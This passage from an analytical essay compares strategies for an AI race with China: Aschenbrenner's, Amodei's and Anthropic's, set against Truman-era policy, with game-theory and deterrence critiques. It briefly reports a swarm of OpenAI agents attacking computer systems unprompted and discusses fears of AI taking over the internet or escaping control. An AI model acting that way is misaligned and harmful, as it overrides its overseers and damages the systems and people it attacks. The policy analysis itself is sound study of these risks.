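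Amodei put more emphasis on chips in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones. In his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he argued that AI smarter than almost all people would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. There would be two AI powers if China could get that many chips, but otherwise the United States and its allies might take a lasting lead, because AI would help them build still better AI. Anthropic's statement the following month, *Paris AI Summit*, also called for democracies to lead in AI and to govern its supply chain.

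Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026 with *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes as a sequel to *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wrote it after the H200 announcement and compared selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He argued that democracies with "predominance in powerful AI" could contain autocracies as well as defend themselves. He was less sure than Aschenbrenner that AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent, but thought the possibility too serious to ignore.

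Amodei also worries more than Aschenbrenner about what the winners of the AI race might do with their power. Aschenbrenner relies on courts, elections and the military chain of command to restrain an American government that has superintelligence. Amodei fears that AI could help a government get around those safeguards, because so few people would be needed to operate it. He would forbid democracies from using AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home, and he lists AI companies, including his own, among the possible threats.

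### A lead without a finish line

In *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, Anthropic estimates that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. China would then not match that year's new American models until 2029 or 2030. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead of two years, the upper end of this range.

Anthropic bases this on compute. It cites a study's estimate that the United States would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, but only if Washington tightens its controls. It also cites an analysis that puts the 2026 output of Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, at 4 per cent of Nvidia's, measured by total processing performance.

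The lead in models was much smaller. Anthropic estimated it as "at least several months" and blamed its small size on smuggled chips, Chinese use of data centres abroad, and distillation attacks, in which developers open thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy what an American model can do. Closing these routes would widen the lead considerably if Anthropic is right, but less if Chinese developers have kept up mainly through their own ideas. Anthropic competes with those developers, so it would gain commercially from the measures it recommends.

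The paper drops the idea of a final victory. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and expects a continuing contest over who builds the best models, who puts them to use and whose technology other countries adopt. Its account therefore has no moment when the United States has won and makes its offer, as Aschenbrenner's does. Anthropic already supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, but thinks they will achieve most when the American lead is large.

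By September 2026 Amodei wanted to slow AI progress, because he was worried by how fast AI had begun to improve itself and by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as they can verify compliance. He argued that a year or two of extra time could greatly reduce the danger without the United States losing its lead.

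Slowing down makes chip controls more important, since a pause in the democracies would otherwise let China catch up. Yet when Amodei (2026) summarised the plan that November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he wrote of "holding the line on export controls" while Washington pursued coordination with China on safety, and did not ask for tighter controls. He welcomed a new hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents, proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and delayed the training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks.

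The entente of 2024 depended on expanding quickly, and Amodei has given that up. He has also become more willing to work with Beijing. In January 2026 he was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, with the possible exception of biological weapons, but by September his plan included coordination with authoritarian governments. But he still wants to keep advanced chips from China, and in November he still rejected a halt to AI development, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

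### The three strategies compared

Amodei and Aschenbrenner both want a coalition of democracies to lead and fear an AI-powered dictatorship. They differ over who should build the technology, how far to trust democratic governments with it, and what China would have to accept. The table compares their views with those of Truman's officials.

| | Truman's officials | Aschenbrenner | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
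| Source of superiority | Industrial strength, control of the seas and the atomic monopoly; after 1949, a much larger arsenal | Superintelligence, built in a government-led project | Powerful AI and control of chips, as for Aschenbrenner, but private companies build the systems and work closely with governments |
| Feared outcome | Moscow gains Eurasia's resources without a war, and Washington restricts freedom at home in response | A dictatorship gets superintelligence first and makes its rule permanent, or a close race ends in disaster | The same, with more concern that democratic governments or AI companies might abuse AI |
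| Role of allies | Washington rebuilds and protects them, but does not want them to form an independent bloc | They supply researchers, chips and industry, and check American power | They secure the chip supply and form the core of a coalition that keeps growing |
| Use of the lead | To rebuild western Germany and Japan while deterring Moscow; later, to regain freedom of action elsewhere | To buy time for safety, then enforce limits on who may have superintelligence | To defend democracies, contain autocracies and, since September 2026, make slower development affordable |
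| Terms offered to the rival | Marshall aid within an open European economy, which Stalin refused | Non-interference and shared benefits once the United States is clearly winning, in return for accepting limits | Shared benefits for giving up the contest, with no promise of non-interference; safety talks can begin before then |

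## The case against, and the points that divide the two sides

Some of the strongest critics of a race for superintelligence accept its supporters' premises. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that superintelligence would let the first country to build it defeat any rival, and that governments understand this and care most about survival. They argue that if both assumptions are true, racing is the wrong choice.

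### Why a race could defeat its own purpose

To defeat a nuclear power, superintelligence would have to stop that power from retaliating. Chinese leaders who saw an American project nearing success would therefore expect to lose their deterrent permanently. They might decide that a limited attack on data centres or chip factories was less dangerous than waiting.

Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to escape this danger, and doubt all of them. China might not realise what was at stake, but then the United States would have no reason to race. Washington might hide the project, but data centres that large are hard to hide. Or China might hold off because it still expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety. Better security does not solve the problem either, because if China could not steal the technology, it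 would have more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which countries that had fallen behind regularly took military action, though players in a game risk much less than governments do.

Two dangers would remain even without a war. An advantage over every other country's forces and AI systems would probably require very sudden progress, which would leave developers little time to learn to control what they had built. The few people in command of the system would also have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the army at home.

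Katzke and Futerman use game theory to argue that the two countries could still avoid a race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building superintelligence whatever the other does, so both build it, although both would prefer that neither did. In the example payoffs below, the American result comes first and higher numbers are better.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China builds |
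|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **US builds** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

Katzke and Futerman think a trust dilemma fits superintelligence better. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. The next table uses their numbers but swaps the two outcomes in which only one side holds back, because the order in their own table contradicts their text.

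| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US builds** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The tables differ only in the value of building superintelligence alone. Katzke and Futerman rate it low because war, loss of control or a seizure of power at home would probably spoil the victory. Aschenbrenner and Amodei think a careful leader could avoid those outcomes, so they would rate it higher. Even in a trust dilemma, a country that expects its rival to build is better off building too, so each needs some assurance that the other won't.

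With these numbers, the United States needs only weak assurance that China will hold back. If *p* is the chance that China holds back, the expected payoff to the United States is 10*p* if it holds back and 1 + *p* if it builds, so holding back is better when *p* is above one in nine. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

That conclusion depends on how bad it would be for the United States to hold back alone. Katzke and Futerman score this outcome at 0, only slightly worse than a race. Someone who expects it to lead to permanent subjection to a dictatorship might score it at −20, and the United States would then need to be about 72 per cent sure that China would hold back too. Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which the United States would build because that is the safer choice. In this example, it sees a 10 per cent chance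 of losing control of its own system and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not.

Inspections often fail because any inspection thorough enough to prove compliance also exposes military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect fewer difficulties with superintelligence, since it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see and that are distinct from those used for most civilian AI. This argument was more convincing in 2024. AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones, so inspectors would have to find out what a data centre's computers were doing, as well as where they were.

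### Sabotage and détente

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies more on threats than on trust. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's AI chief. They predict that any great power would act to stop a rival from getting close to a monopoly on superintelligence. It would first spy on the rival's project, then secretly corrupt its training data or damage its chips. If that failed, it might openly hack the power and cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres.

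In "Superintelligence Strategy", Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a standoff in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Putting data centres underground to protect them would take three to five times as long as building ordinary ones, and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff. To make the standoff safer, they suggest that governments make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections. They object to a bid for monopoly, but they still want the United States to compete by making more chips at home and adopting AI weapons. They also think a treaty with no threat of force behind it would fail.

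History gives this prediction only limited support. As Hendrycks and colleagues point out, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it did not do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Stalin stole American bomb designs but did not attack the plants, which he had no good way to reach. China could reach American data centres, so Stalin's restraint is a poor guide to what Beijing would do. Timing is also harder for sabotage than for nuclear retaliation. A country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, but it would have to stop a superintelligence project before the project succeeded, and its spies might not recognise when to act.

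Niall Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wants the two governments to negotiate before they reach that point. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) compares the present with the late 1950s and early 1960s, when the superpowers came close to nuclear war over Cuba, and compares the AI companies to the American mafia families that were then fighting for dominance. The nuclear arms race became more stable only in the 1970s and 1980s, through arms control and détente, a deliberate easing of tension. Ferguson wants Washington and Beijing to move to that stage now by agreeing on limits to AI and keeping the most dangerous models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, which is unusually good at hacking, from spreading to others. The companies would also stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

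Ferguson mainly fears that China will act while it is still behind in AI. It could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and leave Washington to decide whether to resist. That might give Beijing control of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of the most advanced chips and is therefore the main source of the American advantage.

### Provocation or restraint

The Truman years offer evidence that superiority both provokes and restrains a rival. Stalin answered the rebuilding of western Germany with the Berlin blockade, but he did not attack the airlift and lifted the blockade within a year. American strength seems to have limited his response.

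Amodei's essay of September 2026 drew a quick response from China. He wanted Beijing to help slow AI down, but he also proposed measures that he thought could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). These included a ban on selling China powerful chips and a crackdown on its remote use of data centres abroad, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026).

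Two days later Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) also quotes an editorial in the state-run *Global Times*, which called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the related complaint that Amodei does not discuss the security dilemma and that his hostility to China makes the danger he fears more likely.

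Beijing would probably denounce chip controls whether or not they frightened it, so its statements are weak evidence that the controls provoke it. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised a harder problem for Amodei in an interview with ABC News. She asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States was also restricting China's access to compute.

Anthropic's view that a large American lead helps safety talks is a partial answer, but the early Cold War suggests otherwise. In June 1946, the United States was the only country with the bomb. It proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority but let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused. Ferguson writes that Soviet leaders did not feel ready to discuss arms limits until they had caught up. He thinks China should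 talk now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable to an American attack, but the Soviet Union was in a similar position in 1946. He also thinks Truman's government showed far more restraint than today's, which gives Beijing less reason to trust American promises.

One later agreement fits Anthropic's view better. In 1963 the two superpowers and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground, when the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. But the Cuban crisis had frightened both sides by then, and the treaty did not limit their arsenals. The AI hotline that Washington and Beijing had set up by November 2026 is a similarly modest step. It would be strong evidence for Anthropic's view if China accepted inspections or limits on its most advanced AI while it was still far behind, but if it agreed only after catching up, it would be repeating the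 Soviet pattern.

### How long a lead lasts

The American atomic monopoly lasted four years. In July 1949, a month before the first Soviet test, American intelligence still thought the most likely date was mid-1953. Spies had helped the Soviets build their first bomb, which was largely a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki.

The American lead in AI models is much shorter. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), published in October by the research organisation Forethought, estimates it at a few months, close to Anthropic's figure from May. Both figures are rough, and ABC News reports that some Chinese models are as capable as American ones by some measures. Ferguson cites Anthropic's estimate that others would match Mythos within 6 to 18 months.

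If AI progress becomes as fast as Aschenbrenner expects, a few months could matter more than four years did in the 1940s. The AI lead also differs from the atomic monopoly, which the Soviet Union ended with one successful test, because American companies can release a better model as soon as China matches the last one. In this respect, the AI lead is more like the American lead in warheads, which outlasted the monopoly.

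Parrack thinks the more durable advantage is in compute, where he puts the American lead at about nine to one. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. He estimates that this might let the American company do research only 1.9 times as fast, because researchers cannot do all their work in parallel. China cannot steal a chip factory by hacking, but it might steal a finished model. Parrack warns that American companies are not on course to protect their models against a determined government, and that the lead is "functionally illusory" if China can copy them.

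So far, a very large lead in compute has produced only a small lead in models. Anthropic attributes this to gaps in the controls, while Chinese commentators credit their country's open-source developers. Tighter controls would help show who is right. If Washington closed the gaps and Chinese models fell further behind, Anthropic's explanation would look correct. If Chinese models still trailed American ones by only a few months, compute would matter less than Anthropic and Parrack believe.

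### From technical lead to political results

The atomic monopoly did not win concessions in Eastern Europe, stop communists from taking power in Czechoslovakia, or keep them from nearly winning the civil war in China. The bomb was too destructive for Truman to threaten its use over most disputes, and other governments knew this. Economic aid did more than the bomb to shape Western Europe.

Ferguson sees similar limits in the 2026 war with Iran. American forces, with some help from AI, struck more than 2,000 targets in four days, and the United States killed Iran's supreme leader. Yet in June it still could not reopen the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran had closed with threats, mines and a few drone strikes. Ferguson thinks press reports exaggerated AI's role, so the war is better evidence of the limits of precise bombing than of the limits of AI.

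Others doubt that there is a single race to win. They include Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, and Dan Wang, who writes on Chinese technology and industry. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, engineers and logistics should count for so little. Anthropic accepts part of this criticism. It thinks China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster at home and selling them cheaply abroad.

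The best reply is that superintelligence would be much more useful than the bomb. It would speed up work on every kind of weapon and on most other things. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "subnuclear dominance", in which a country overwhelms its rivals with cyberweapons or drones but leaves their nuclear deterrent intact. A president could use such weapons in disputes where a nuclear threat would not be believable. The number of AI workers would matter too. Parrack calculates that if China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left as China to run AI in its economy and armed forces.

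How much of this advantage would last depends on how suddenly it came. Katzke and Futerman argue that if AI improved armies gradually, other countries would adopt it too and keep up. The one small test so far is Mythos, which Ferguson wrote in June that the United States would have for at least six months before China had anything like it. Beijing's reaction to Amodei in September gave no sign that this lead had made it more willing to accept American terms. A longer lead in a militarily useful ability would be a better test, especially if China then gave up a policy it cared about.

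### Time for safety

Truman's officials never had to worry that the bomb would escape their control. Katzke and Futerman note in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a shorter version of their argument, that nuclear weapons need people to operate them, whereas superintelligence could act by itself. The nearest equivalent was a fear that the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that Arthur Compton, a leading physicist on the project, would accept a risk of no more than three in a million, and calculations put the real risk lower. Physicists could settle that question before the test, but AI developers have no comparable calculation, and every more capable system raises the question of control again.

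The Truman years show how a government may behave when its lead is slipping. In October 1949 the government's scientific advisers on atomic energy, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman went ahead three months later, largely because the Soviet Union might build one first.

Both sides of the AI debate expect similar pressure to take risks. Anthropic warns that a close race would push companies to release models without proper testing and make governments reluctant to regulate them. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would accept a 10 per cent or greater chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. Anthropic thinks a larger lead would ease the pressure, but it can do so only if the leader is willing to give up some of that lead.

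President Trump has shown little willingness to do so. In May 2026 he postponed an order on voluntary government reviews of advanced models because, Ferguson reports, he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed a weaker version in June. In September he answered calls for a slowdown by saying "whoever wins AI, wins".

Anthropic was more cautious and delayed its next model. Parrack argues that the whole country has room to slow down. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks or months, so a steadier pace might lose little time. The United States could also match China's research with a fraction of its compute and use the rest for safety and security. But this works only if export controls hold and China does not steal the models. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) adds another condition,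 that Washington make a serious effort to ensure China slows down too.

A Chinese model that matched the best American one would be the clearest test of whether a slowdown could last despite the fear of losing. How developers used the extra time would also matter. Amodei argues that there was little point in slowing down in 2023, when researchers could learn little about controlling powerful models from the weak ones they had, but that today's models are a "gold mine" of such evidence. If another year of study did not make AI easier to control, even a long lead would only postpone the danger.
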